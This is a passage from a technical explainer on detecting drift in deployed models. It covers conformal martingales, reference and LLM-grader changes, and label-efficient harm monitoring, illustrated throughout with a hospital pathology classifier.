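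In these tests, the choice of score mattered far more than the choice of alarm rule. For a score based on a random forest's errors, the median delay was 70 observations with Ville's inequality (threshold 100), 68 with CUSUM (threshold 10,000) and 64 with Shiryaev–Roberts (threshold one million). The delays are similar partly because only 1,000 observations came before the drift. By then, the Simple Jumper's capital is typically about 0.02, so it has to grow about 5,000-fold to reach 100, which is not far from the 10,000-fold growth CUSUM requires.

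The methods differ more when the change follows a longer quiet period. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulated normally distributed data whose mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations, and compared an ordinary conformal martingale with one that restarts its bets. Both had a 5% limit on the lifetime chance of a false alarm. For the latest change they tried, restarting made the median delay about 350 times shorter. They stopped each run after a fixed time, so the true gap may be larger. In a separate simulation with an average interval of 10,000, restarting a mixture of five bets also shortened the delay compared with the earlier CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions. During a long quiet period, an ordinary mixture loses most of the capital in its boldest bets, so they have little left to stake when the change comes. Both simulations used a single abrupt change in artificial data. Delays would be longer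 under gradual drift, because the first changed observations would look almost normal.

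## What happens when the reference itself drifts?

All of these thresholds depend on the reference still representing good service. But a stored sample can become outdated, or contain faulty data from the start. Somebody can retrain the reference model. If a language model grades the deployed model's answers, the provider can update that grader without notice. Any of these can trigger an alarm while the deployed model works as well as before, or prevent one when it gets worse.

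### Outdated and contaminated samples

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and a pathologist confirms that the classifier does as well on the new slides as on the old ones. The stored sample still comes from the old scanner, so every weekly test finds a difference, and the engineer learns to ignore the alarm. When a bad batch of stain arrives a month later, the alarm is already going off every week, so she can't tell from it that anything new has happened. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in industry with digital twins, which are computer models that run alongside machines and track their condition. They warn that a drift detector tied to data once identified as normal stays anchored to outdated concepts.

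Faulty data in the sample usually has the opposite effect and hides drift. Suppose 50 of the 999 reference slides are blurred, unnoticed, and all 50 have higher scores than any sharp slide. If a new blurred slide's score follows the same distribution as theirs, its conformal p-value is equally likely to be any of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.051, so it is at or below 0.02 only 39% of the time. With only the 949 sharp slides as the reference, the p-value would always be about 0.001.

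*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proposes approximately cleaning such a sample before computing the p-values. But cleaning can also remove valid slides. If the engineer deletes the 80 highest-scoring slides, she removes the 50 blurred ones and also 30 sharp slides of rare tissue. About 3% of ordinary slides show such tissue, and each would then get a p-value of about 0.001. It is safer for a person to look at the 80 slides before deleting any.

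A reference that keeps taking in live data can also become contaminated, as happened in the earlier experiment when the red wines entered the comparison group.

### Fixed and moving references

An engineer can compare a model's current behaviour with a fixed period, such as the first week after deployment, or with a moving one, such as last week. Suppose a classifier's accuracy starts at 95% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. Suppose also that she can measure it exactly each day, and that an alarm goes off when it is at least two points below the reference.

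| Day | Accuracy | Fall since a week earlier | Fall since day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 93.0% | 0.7 points | 2.0 points (alarm) |
| 60 | 89.0% | 0.7 points | 6.0 points |

The comparison with last week never triggers an alarm, however long the decline lasts. A moving reference can detect a steady decline only if accuracy falls faster than the threshold divided by the lag, which here is 2 points over 7 days, or about 0.29 points a day. A four-week lag lowers this limit to about 0.07 points a day. The first comparison with that lag is possible on day 28, and it would trigger the alarm because accuracy has by then fallen by 2.8 points.

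The disadvantage of a fixed reference is that it can keep the alarm on after a harmless change. Suppose the engineer has no labels and tracks the classifier's average confidence instead, and the new scanner lowers it by three points without affecting any diagnosis. With a fixed reference, the alarm stays on until somebody replaces the reference. If each day is compared with the same day last week, the alarm stops after seven days, because the reference then comes from the new scanner too.

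Engineers use both moving and fixed references. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) applies a moving reference to one real data set and a fixed one to data from the online retailer Trendyol, where the fixed reference also greatly reduced computation. Window length involves a similar trade-off. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), small windows are better at detecting sudden drift but may miss gradual change, while large ones can miss rapid drift.

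In their study of 189 commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues compared adjacent 24-hour windows, whose centres are one day apart, so the reference moved over time. If a model's log probabilities drift steadily by 0.1 a day, the average gap S stays near 0.1, far below the limit of 1.0, and the drift isn't flagged. After 30 days the log probabilities have moved by 3.0, making a typical candidate token about 20 times more or less likely. Even a steady drift of more than 1.0 a day could go undetected, because it also raises the recent average that S has to exceed.

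Comparing adjacent windows works well when a provider replaces a model all at once, as providers often do. But a provider might move its customers in stages. Suppose the old and new models differ by 2.0, and the provider moves another tenth of all requests to the new one each day. The average then shifts by 0.2 a day, and S mostly stays well below 1.0 throughout the replacement. If the customer also compared the latest 24 responses with 24 from the day she accepted the endpoint, the difference would pass 1.0 after about five days. She has already paid for these responses, so the extra comparison costs almost nothing. However, a harmless hardware change could keep this alarm on permanently.

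### When both models learn the same fault

Retraining a reference model changes the disagreement rate even if the deployed model stays the same. Suppose f is wrong on 6% of slides, g on 7%, and both on the same 3%. By the earlier formula, they disagree on 6 + 7 − (2 × 3) = 7%. If the vendor improves g so that it is wrong on only 4%, still including the shared 3%, disagreement falls to 4%. An engineer who didn't know about the retraining might think f had improved.

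The problem is worse if both models learn from the same faulty data, because both can make more errors without disagreeing more often. Suppose a bug in the hospital's export software labels all slides with very small tumours as healthy. These make up 8% of slides, and both models used to classify them correctly. After retraining on the exported labels, both miss the tumours. Their error rates rise to 14% and 15%, and the share of slides that both get wrong rises to 11%. The models still disagree on 14 + 15 − (2 × 11) = 7% of slides. A test on the exported labels would not reveal the fault either, because those labels contain the same mistake.

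If the hospital had retrained only f, the disagreement rate would have jumped from 7% to 15%. It should therefore avoid retraining both models at once from the same export. Keeping the old g running for a few months takes some computing time, and g may get worse on newer slides. But a pathologist should read the cases where it disagrees with the new f before the hospital trusts the retraining.

### Graders that change

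A hospital could also use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the rented model's reports and raise an alarm when the average grade falls. If the provider updates the judge, the grades can change while the reports stay the same.

The Perspective API is a commercial service that rates how toxic a text is, and its operators retrain it frequently. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used a newer version to rescore the language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, and the models' ranking changed. Studies that combined old scores with new ones may therefore have reached the wrong conclusions about which models were less toxic.

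Updates to language models have similar effects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores across five version updates. The researchers had predicted that an update would change how strict a grader was but not how well its scores agreed with human scores. Strictness changed in all five cases, but agreement also changed in four. Two successive updates to Claude Sonnet moved agreement in opposite directions.

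*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common belief that newer graders are stricter. Older and newer versions of three open models scored the same machine learning research proposals. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations, and the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed. Grading twice with the same version also changes the top 30%, so the last column gives the additional change from the update.

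| Update | Average score | Top 30% that changed | Added by the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma became stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, although its average score hardly changed. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. A hospital using such a grader could see steady grades while its reports got much worse. On code reviews, the same version still distinguished good work from bad, so testing a grader on one kind of text is weak evidence of how it will grade another.

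A newer grader is not reliably better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive versions of MiniMax's models and found no robust gain from one release to the next. They also found that polling a grader repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that a fixed grader can stop matching human standards when the cases change. For example, the hospital might begin to treat a rare cancer that the grader has little information about. Rewriting the grader's instructions may help with the new cases but can also make the grader worse at cases it used to handle well.

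### Telling a changed grader from a worse model

When grades fall, the engineer needs to know whether to repair the reporting model or the grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two causes with an anchor set, a fixed list of items that people have already graded.

For every five live items, the monitor sends one randomly chosen anchor to the current grader and records the gap between its grade and the human one. A change in the reporting model cannot affect this gap, because the anchors and their human grades stay the same. One test martingale monitors the live grades for a fall, and others monitor the anchor gap for movement in either direction. If the anchor alarm goes off before the live alarm, or within W items after it, the verdict is that the grader has changed. If the live alarm goes off and no anchor alarm follows within W items, the verdict is that the reporting model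 has got worse.

The waiting period W is necessary because a stricter grader also lowers the live grades, and the live alarm may go off first. Li tested this on answers from an AI assistant, using 200 anchors and telling the grader to be stricter. When only the grader had changed, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of 60 runs with W = 50, and in 3 of 60 with W = 300. In a second experiment with text summaries, the errors fell from three to none. A longer wait delays the conclusion that the product is at fault but does not make the method less likely to detect a decline.

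If the product and the grader both change, the rule is designed to attribute the drift to the grader, so the engineer has to check the product again after fixing the grader.

Detecting a small change in the grader requires many anchors. Li also replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, which raised average grades by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five live items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 items, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each. Even with the larger set-up, detection on assistant answers took a median of about 500 live items, because 500 items yield only 100 anchor grades. The method never attributed this change to the product, but that result is partly guaranteed, since a more lenient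 grader cannot cause grades to fall.

Li staged both changes, so the experiments don't show how often providers make such changes or how large they are. They do show that the usual practice, a repeated z-test, is worse. This test recalculates the gap in standard errors after every new anchor grade. With a 5% threshold, it raised false alarms in 75% of the streams of assistant answers and 67% of the streams of summaries when nothing had changed.

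An anchor set cannot reveal the problem in *PromptOps*, because a grader can grade the old anchors as well as before but fail on a new kind of report. The human grades can also become outdated. If pathologists adopt a new reporting standard and the provider updates the grader to match, the anchor alarm goes off even though the grader is now correct. Li therefore recommends refreshing the anchors periodically, which means paying people to grade again.

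### How WATCH adapts its reference

Instead of replacing an outdated sample, an engineer can change how much each stored case counts. This is the idea behind WATCH, the method by Prinster and colleagues whose detection delays appeared in the previous section. For the pathology classifier, it would work as follows:

1. The engineer collects reference slides with known diagnoses. She scores each one by how badly f did on it, for example one minus the probability that f gave to the correct diagnosis.
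2. Whenever the diagnosis of a new slide arrives, WATCH computes the slide's conformal p-value, and the main test martingale bets on it.
3. A second martingale looks only at the inputs. Its score is the distance from a new slide to the most similar known one, so it needs no diagnosis.
4. When the second martingale passes a set threshold, WATCH stops adding slides to the reference. It trains a small classifier to tell new slides from old ones, and uses the result to estimate how much more common each kind of slide has become. That ratio is the slide's weight.
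5. From then on, the p-value counts weights instead of slides. If the main martingale still reaches its threshold, WATCH raises an alarm.

Apart from a random tie-break, the new p-value is

p = (weight of reference slides with a higher score + weight of the new slide) / total weight.

Suppose the reference has 800 slides from patients under 60 and 200 from older patients, and f does worse on the older group. A new clinic then raises the older group's share from 20% to 50%. A new slide from an older patient arrives, and 20 reference slides have higher scores, all of them from older patients. Without weights, p = 21/1,001 ≈ 0.021. The weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger ones, so the weighted value is

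p = (20 × 2.5 + 2.5) / (200 × 2.5 + 800 × 0.625 + 2.5) ≈ 0.052.

The slide now looks less unusual, as it should, since such slides have become more common.

Reweighting fails if the reference contains nothing similar to the new cases. If the clinic starts sending slides from children, no weighting of adult slides can show how f should perform on them. Reweighting also fails if the diagnostic standard changes, because the old scores no longer apply to any slide. The main martingale can then grow and trigger an alarm. If the input martingale has stayed low, Prinster and colleagues interpret the alarm as concept shift.

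One test of WATCH used survey data on medical spending and a model that predicts a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After 500 of 3,000 new cases, the mix of people was changed, but the ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. On average over 200 runs, an ordinary conformal martingale raised a needless alarm, while WATCH did not and narrowed the ranges to suit the new cases.

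A second experiment used small photographs, some with altered brightness. When more than half were unaltered and the rest had the mildest alteration, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. With a medium alteration and 40% of the photographs unaltered, WATCH reacted but still raised no alarm. It raised one at the strongest alteration, with 30% unaltered. These results are averages over only five runs.

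The method limits false alarms only if the p-values are independent when nothing but the mix of inputs has changed. Prinster and colleagues originally claimed to prove this independence for any distribution, given correct weights, but later found a counterexample with three observations. They found the mistake after using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The corrected theorem also assumes bag sufficiency, which means that a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. If a scanner's lamp warms up slowly, so that each slide resembles the one just before it, the order matters and the assumption fails. Prinster and colleagues say the correction does not affect their experiments, because independent observations always satisfy the assumption.

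WATCH has two limits that matter more to a hospital. Its main martingale needs the correct diagnoses. Without them, only the input martingale can run, and it detects change rather than harm. WATCH can also fail to raise an alarm while the error rate rises. Suppose f is wrong on 4% of slides from younger patients and 20% of slides from older ones. If the older group's share grows from 20% to 50%, f's overall error rate rises from 7.2% to 12%. The reweighted reference predicts this rise, so there is no reason for an alarm. WATCH would widen its predicted ranges to compensate, but a hospital that wants an alarm when the error rate reaches 10% has to track that rate as well.

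### What the safeguards cost

The simplest protection against slow drift is to keep an old anchor beside a moving reference. For the classifier, the anchor could be a few hundred slides from the first month after installation. With two alarms, the engineer can keep the lifetime chance of a false alarm at 1% by raising the threshold of each martingale from 100 to 200. With the cautious bet and p-values of 0.05, the alarm then takes 15 observations instead of 13. The anchor takes little storage, but staff time is more of a burden because somebody has to investigate each lasting difference from the anchor and record whether it is harmless.

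She can also compare the reference with itself. She can test the first half of a stored sample against the second half, or send a reference model or grader the same items at intervals and compare its answers with the stored ones. These checks take little effort but have limited statistical power. With 1,000 reference slides and a violation rate of 4%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a change of two points could easily go unnoticed. A fault that was present throughout, such as the 50 blurred slides spread evenly over the period, would not show up.

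Freezing a model's version prevents unannounced changes only if the hospital holds the weights itself and pays for the hardware to run them. Renting a dated version is weaker protection because the provider can restrict access. During the study behind *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider did this with Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like the researchers'. The researchers noticed within hours because they regularly sent fixed test prompts at temperature zero. Even a frozen reference can become outdated, as in the examples of the new scanner and the rare cancer.

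The hospital will eventually have to replace a reference, and it should do so only after a check with labels. Chen and colleagues include such a check in their digital twins. Before putting an updated model into service, they compare its errors with the old model's on the same observations, and resample blocks of consecutive observations to see whether the improvement could be due to chance. In a simulated metal-printing process, the simulation provides the correct labels, but a hospital has to pay a pathologist for them. If f's error rate is about 5%, 300 labelled slides measure it with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and 1,000 slides with 0.7. A new reference sample that passes a check on 300 slides could therefore come from a period when f was already two points worse.

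For graders, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on items of known quality. If the new version gives most items the same score or barely separates good from bad, the hospital should not use it. If it reorders the items more than a repeat run does, the hospital should regrade its old reports or keep the old version. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, converting old scores to the new scale may be enough. Zhang and Yang set the exact limits after seeing much of their data, so two later pairs of commercial models are the only independent tests.

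One of those pairs shows how a small audit can understate drift. On 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two versions put 12.5% of items on opposite sides of the cut-off. On the larger pool, the figures were 0.73 and 33%. Converting the scores with a formula fitted to the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%, which is still a lot if the cut-off decides which reports a pathologist reads.

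Repeated replacements can also recreate the problem of the moving reference. If the hospital accepts each new reference as long as f's error rate is no more than two points higher than at the last replacement, the error rate could rise by ten points over five replacements without any check failing. The hospital should therefore measure the increase from the error rate at installation, unless it has deliberately decided to accept a higher baseline.

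## Can an alarm tell harmful drift from harmless drift without labels?

A hospital needs labels before it replaces a reference because most of the alarms described so far respond to change, and change is often harmless. An alarm that used only unlabelled slides and went off only when f's error rate had risen would save the cost of labelling. No method can do this for every kind of drift, but some can for particular kinds, and a few labels make up for much of what they miss.

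### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 slides from this month and f's answers to them. f is wrong on 5% of the slides if nothing has changed, but on 20% if a professional body has changed the diagnostic standard. The slides are the same in both cases, and so are f's answers, its confidence, its answers to rotated copies and its disagreements with a reference model.

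An alarm without labels is computed from these quantities, so it goes off with the same probability in both worlds. Collecting more slides doesn't change this. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that extra unlabelled inputs make the estimate of the input distribution more precise but cannot show which labels go with the inputs.

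The problem extends beyond new standards. Even an engineer who knows the old distribution of slides and diagnoses perfectly, and the new distribution of slides, may be unable to work out a classifier's new accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that she can do so for an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge and her assumptions about the drift leave exactly one possibility for the new p(y|x), the probability of each diagnosis given a slide. The paper also shows that the same data can imply different error rates depending on whether she assumes covariate shift or label shift.

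A simple version of their example has only dark and pale slides, and f predicts "tumour" for every dark one. In the past, 10% of slides showed a tumour. Dark slides made up 90% of the tumour slides and 10% of the healthy ones, so they were 18% of the total. Half of the dark slides showed a tumour, and f's error rate was 10%. This month, 50% of the slides are dark.

- If this is covariate shift, half of the dark slides still show a tumour. f is wrong on the other half and on about 1% of the pale slides, so its error rate has risen to about 26%.
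- If this is label shift, 90% of tumour slides and 10% of healthy slides are still dark. Half of all slides must then show a tumour, and f's error rate is still 10%.

The drift is harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and no number of unlabelled slides can show which case applies.

### What each assumption rules out

An engineer who is willing to make an assumption about the drift can estimate the error rate without new labels.

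| Assumption | How she estimates the error rate | What she has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with no unfamiliar slides | Reweight old errors by how common each kind of slide has become | A new diagnostic standard, or new kinds of slide |
| Label shift | Reweight old errors by how common each diagnosis has become | A stain or scanner that changes how a diagnosis looks |
| Gradual change | Pass labels from each week's slides to the most similar ones a week later | Sudden jumps, or a new standard for slides that look the same |
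| Stable link between confidence and error | Count the answers below a confidence threshold | A rise in confident mistakes |

Label shift gives the simplest calculation. The share of tumours that f misses, m, and the share of healthy slides that it wrongly flags, a, both stay the same. If r is the new share of tumour slides, which the engineer can estimate from f's answers as in the pneumonia example, then

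error rate = r × m + (1 − r) × a.

With m = 20% and a = 2%, the error rate is 3.8% when 10% of slides show a tumour and 7.4% when 30% do. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) extends the formula to cases where the disease rate changes by different amounts in different groups, such as younger and older patients. The engineer applies it to each group and averages the results, weighted by group size.

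Garg and colleagues' own method, Average Thresholded Confidence, relies on the link between confidence and error. If f was wrong on 5% of old labelled slides, the engineer finds the confidence level that 5% of those slides fell below. If 9% of this month's slides fall below the same level, she estimates an error rate of 9%. In tests on image and text collections, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues stress that their method, like every such method, must fail on some kinds of drift.

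Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption is false, but not that it is true. For example, if a kind of slide appears that nobody has seen before, label shift among known diagnoses can't be the whole explanation.

Disagreement methods also rely on assumptions, and this includes D3M, which Nguyen and colleagues claim ignores harmless shifts. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim for CALD, which monitors prior-fitted networks. These models for tabular data read a set of labelled examples along with each new case and need no retraining for a new task. CALD briefly trains the last part of the network to change its answers on a new batch while staying correct on some labelled "anchor" cases. If the batch resembles familiar data, these aims conflict and the network does worse on the anchors. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the anchor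 loss is unusually low.

In tests on 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 alternatives at detecting harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on harmless ones. Its guarantees are narrower, and as with Detectron, the limit on false alarms does not cover harmless drift. The proof that CALD detects harm applies only to very large shifts, and the condition the proof requires failed on all ten benchmarks where the researchers estimated it. In the main comparison, as in the D3M tests, they also used data they knew had shifted to help choose a setting.

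### Tracking the error rate with labels

With labels, the engineer can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when

L_t > U_old + ε.

Here U_old is an upper confidence limit on f's original error rate, and L_t is a lower confidence limit on its average error rate since deployment, after t labelled slides. The tolerance ε is the largest rise in error rate the hospital will ignore. Suppose f was wrong on 5% of 1,000 old slides, which gives an upper limit of about 6.5%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm goes off when L_t passes 8.5%.

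The engineer can recalculate L_t after every label because it comes from the betting methods described earlier and holds at all times at once. If U_old has a 2.5% chance of being too low and L_t a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. Unlike the guarantees for most other monitors, this one covers harmless drift as well as unchanged data. It needs no assumption about the kind of drift, which may even continue while the test is running. (The labelled cases do have to be independent.)

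Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the rule, with a tolerance of ten points, on handwritten digits that had been blurred, crossed with zigzag lines or moved sideways. Only the sideways move was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest change to a person. On photographs with three densities of fog and a tolerance of five points, only the densest fog consistently raised an alarm. They also ran conformal test martingales on simulated data and found that these behaved much the same under slow harmless and slow harmful drift, even though their scores used the labels. The martingales also have no tolerance that an engineer could express as a loss of accuracy.

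The rule can miss a recent rise in errors because L_t refers to the average since deployment. If f is wrong on 5% of the first 9,000 slides and 15% of the next 1,000, the average is only 6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step, so that recent errors aren't averaged with older, better results. But the engineer then gets a minimum average time between false alarms instead of a lifetime limit.

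The labels are a bigger difficulty. The method can use late labels, but if diagnoses take eight weeks to arrive, the alarm is at least eight weeks late. The labelled slides also have to be representative of the rest. If only suspicious slides lead to a follow-up examination, the method tracks the error rate on those slides alone, and tumours that f confidently misses may never enter the calculation.

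### Predicted errors in place of true ones

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, kept this framework but replaced the true errors with predicted ones. For the pathology classifier, it would work as follows:

1. The engineer trains an error estimator, a model that predicts from a slide how wrong f is likely to be.
2. On other labelled slides, she picks a threshold for flagging slides as probable errors. She looks for one that catches as many real errors as possible while keeping false flags to at most 20% of all flags.
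3. After deployment, she tracks the share of slides that the estimator flags.
4. From that share she subtracts the share of falsely flagged slides in the old data, along with margins for sampling error. The result is a lower limit on f's new error rate, and she raises an alarm when it is too high.

Suppose f was wrong on 5% of the old slides. The estimator also flagged 5% of the old slides, but only 4% of the old slides were flagged correctly and 1% were false flags. This month it flags 10% of slides. If false flags still make up at most 1% of slides, f is wrong on at least 10 − 1 = 9% of them, ignoring sampling error.

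The estimator can be fairly inaccurate because it only has to rank slides roughly by how wrong f is. If most of f's errors occur in a few groups of patients, the estimator can learn which groups without knowing the correct diagnosis for anyone in them. In experiments by Amoukou and colleagues with four tabular datasets, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but caught 40% to 90% of the large errors. After the data shifted, false flags almost always stayed below 25% of the total.

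The method raises a false alarm when the share of false flags rises enough. If a new scanner makes easy slides look like hard ones, the 10% of slides that are flagged might consist of 4% real errors and 6% false flags. The estimator misses errors on another 1% of slides, so f's error rate is still 5%. The method can also miss harmful drift. If a new stain makes tumours look like ordinary healthy tissue, the estimator may flag no more slides than before while f's error rate rises to 20%.

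Amoukou and colleagues found that their assumption about false flags failed in about half of the cases they tested, but often by less than one percentage point. This is reassuring for similar shifts, though a hospital can't check the assumption without labels.

They created most of these shifts by leaving a group of records out of the training data and gradually adding it back. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A second method, which put the predicted errors straight into Podkopaev and Ramdas's formula, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not fully comparable, because each method's list of harmful shifts came from running that same method with true labels.

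A more realistic test used income models trained on 2014 census data from single US states and applied to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm was therefore good evidence of harm, but the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that a model still worked.

All these figures are for a more sensitive version of the test, which compares flagged errors now with those before. In the example, it would compare 9% with 4% rather than with f's full error rate of 5%. This version can raise an alarm when errors merely move from unflagged slides to flagged ones.

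Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron on health survey data. With the largest batches, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts and their method detected 74%, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% of theirs. The experiment may be unfair to Detectron, because on batches of 100 records without any simulated shift, it raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 runs (66%), when its threshold should have kept this to about 5%. The batches may therefore have differed from Detectron's reference data in a way the researchers did not intend.

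### A few true labels correct many predicted ones

Predicted errors are plentiful but may be biased, while true errors are unbiased but scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. A second model, g, supplies a substitute label for every slide, so a predicted error is simply a disagreement between f and g. The estimate of f's error rate is

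(disagreement on unlabelled slides) + (true error rate on labelled slides) − (disagreement on labelled slides).

Suppose f and g disagree on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled slides. A pathologist labels another 100 slides, and f is wrong on seven of them but disagrees with g on ten. On the labelled slides, disagreement overstates f's error rate by three percentage points, so the corrected estimate of f's error rate on the unlabelled slides is 12 − 3 = 9%.

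The estimate is right on average no matter how bad g is. The labelled and unlabelled slides come from the same stream, so the expected disagreement is the same on both and cancels out, leaving the true error rate. This requires the pathologist to label a random sample. A bad g makes the estimate noisier, so Zhang and colleagues multiply both disagreement terms by a weight chosen from earlier data. The weight falls towards zero if g's disagreements are poor predictors of f's errors.

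A good g reduces the number of labels the engineer needs. For example, suppose f is wrong on 8% of slides and disagrees with g on 10%, and 6% of slides fall in both groups. With 15 unlabelled slides for every labelled one and the best weight, the engineer needs about 38% fewer labels to get the same standard error.

Zhang and colleagues turned the estimate into an alarm by using it in Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule. They tested the alarm on an image classifier given increasingly noisy photographs and on a small language model given harder questions. Each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones.

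| Task | True error rate passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The predicted labels shortened the delay by 20% for photographs and 12% for questions. On the photographs, a monitor that used no true labels, based on an idea similar to Amoukou and colleagues', raised no alarm during the test. Better substitute labels brought the alarm earlier for the language model, from about step 509 when a small model with three billion weights supplied the labels to step 450 when GPT-4.1 did.

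In repeated runs of the question task without harmful drift, the share with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target throughout. That target is generous, though, and most of the experiments allowed an even higher 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A hospital that wanted a 1% chance would have to wait longer for an alarm. The savings may also shrink after real drift, because a change that makes f and g fail together weakens the link between disagreement and error. The labelled slides would still keep the estimate unbiased.

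### How many labels reveal a rise from 5% to 8%?

Suppose the engineer knows that f's error rate used to be 5% and wants to notice if it has risen to 8%. She plans a single test with a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. The false alarm rate requires a threshold 1.645 standard errors above 5%, and the detection rate requires the threshold to be 0.84 standard errors below 8%. The two distances have to add up to three points, so the number of labels is

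n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.03]² ≈ 380.

Someone who checks 380 slides expects to find 19 errors if the model's error rate is still 5% and about 30 if it is 8%. They conclude that the model has got worse if they find at least 27. Checking the slides takes a pathologist about 32 hours, at five minutes a slide.

Small changes to the question greatly change the number of labels she needs. If the 5% is itself an estimate from 1,000 labelled slides, she needs about 570 new labels instead of 380. If the hospital tolerates a rise of two points and wants proof that the error rate is above 7%, she needs about 4,200, because 8% is only one point above that limit. A tolerance prevents alarms about trivial harm, but proving moderate harm then takes many more labels.

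The choice of confidence limit also affects how many labels are needed. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that works for any error rate, needs about 1,660 labels to reach a margin of error of three points. It needs that many because it allows for errors as variable as coin tosses, and errors that occur 5% of the time vary much less. Podkopaev and Ramdas got much tighter limits from methods that adapt to the variation in the data.

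The engineer can also bet on each label as it arrives. She multiplies her capital by 1.6 for every error and by about 0.97 for every correct answer, which is a fair bet at an error rate of 5%. She raises an alarm when her capital reaches 20 times its starting value, so the lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The alarm takes about 370 labels on average if the error rate is 8% from the start, and about 44 if it is 20%.

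### Using unlabelled alarms to decide when to buy labels

Labelling 380 slides every week would take a pathologist about 1,650 hours a year. It would take less time to run a monitor that needs no labels, such as the rotation check, every week and label 380 slides only when it raises an alarm. With a false alarm rate of 2% a week, the monitor would raise about one false alarm a year, which would take 32 hours of labelling. Harmless drift would cause some additional alarms. The labels can then be used to check whether the drift is harmful, and after a false alarm this check wrongly indicates harm only about 5% of the time.

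*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a rule for the period when labels are still coming in. If a detector detects drift but labels are too scarce for safe retraining, the system alerts staff and increases monitoring. It retrains the model only if enough labels accumulate while the drift signal is still active and the model's performance has fallen past a set limit.

Uncertainty about the error rate could also trigger an alarm. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in the table that passes labels from week to week. It matches this week's slides with similar ones from last week, and so on back to the original labelled slides. If a slide's chain of matches leads back to both tumours and healthy tissue, its label is uncertain. When the average uncertainty passes a threshold,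 the method triggers a request for true labels for the most uncertain slides. Regular relabelling matters because the largest possible error in the estimate grows with every step, even under gradual drift. But if a new stain makes tumours resemble healthy tissue, all their matches may lead back to healthy slides, and the method would then wrongly label the tumours as healthy with certainty.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also recommends labelling the cases where models are most uncertain, because they often perform worst there. This finds errors quickly, but the engineer can't use the error rate among those cases as f's overall error rate. Suppose f is uncertain about 100 of 1,000 slides. A pathologist labels all 100 and finds 30 errors, then labels a random 100 of the other 900 and finds two. Pooling the labels gives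 32 errors in 200 slides, or 16%. But each randomly chosen slide represents nine of the 900, so the correct estimate is (30 + 9 × 2)/1,000 = 4.8%.

Some drift, such as a new diagnostic standard, leaves no trace in the unlabelled data, so an unlabelled alarm won't prompt anyone to collect labels. The hospital therefore also needs to label a small random sample of slides at all times. Labelling 20 slides a week would take about 87 hours a year. At that rate, ignoring any capital lost before the change, the bet described above would detect a jump in the error rate from 5% to 20% in two or three weeks, but would take more than four months to detect a rise to 8%.

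## What does the pattern of alarms say about the cause?

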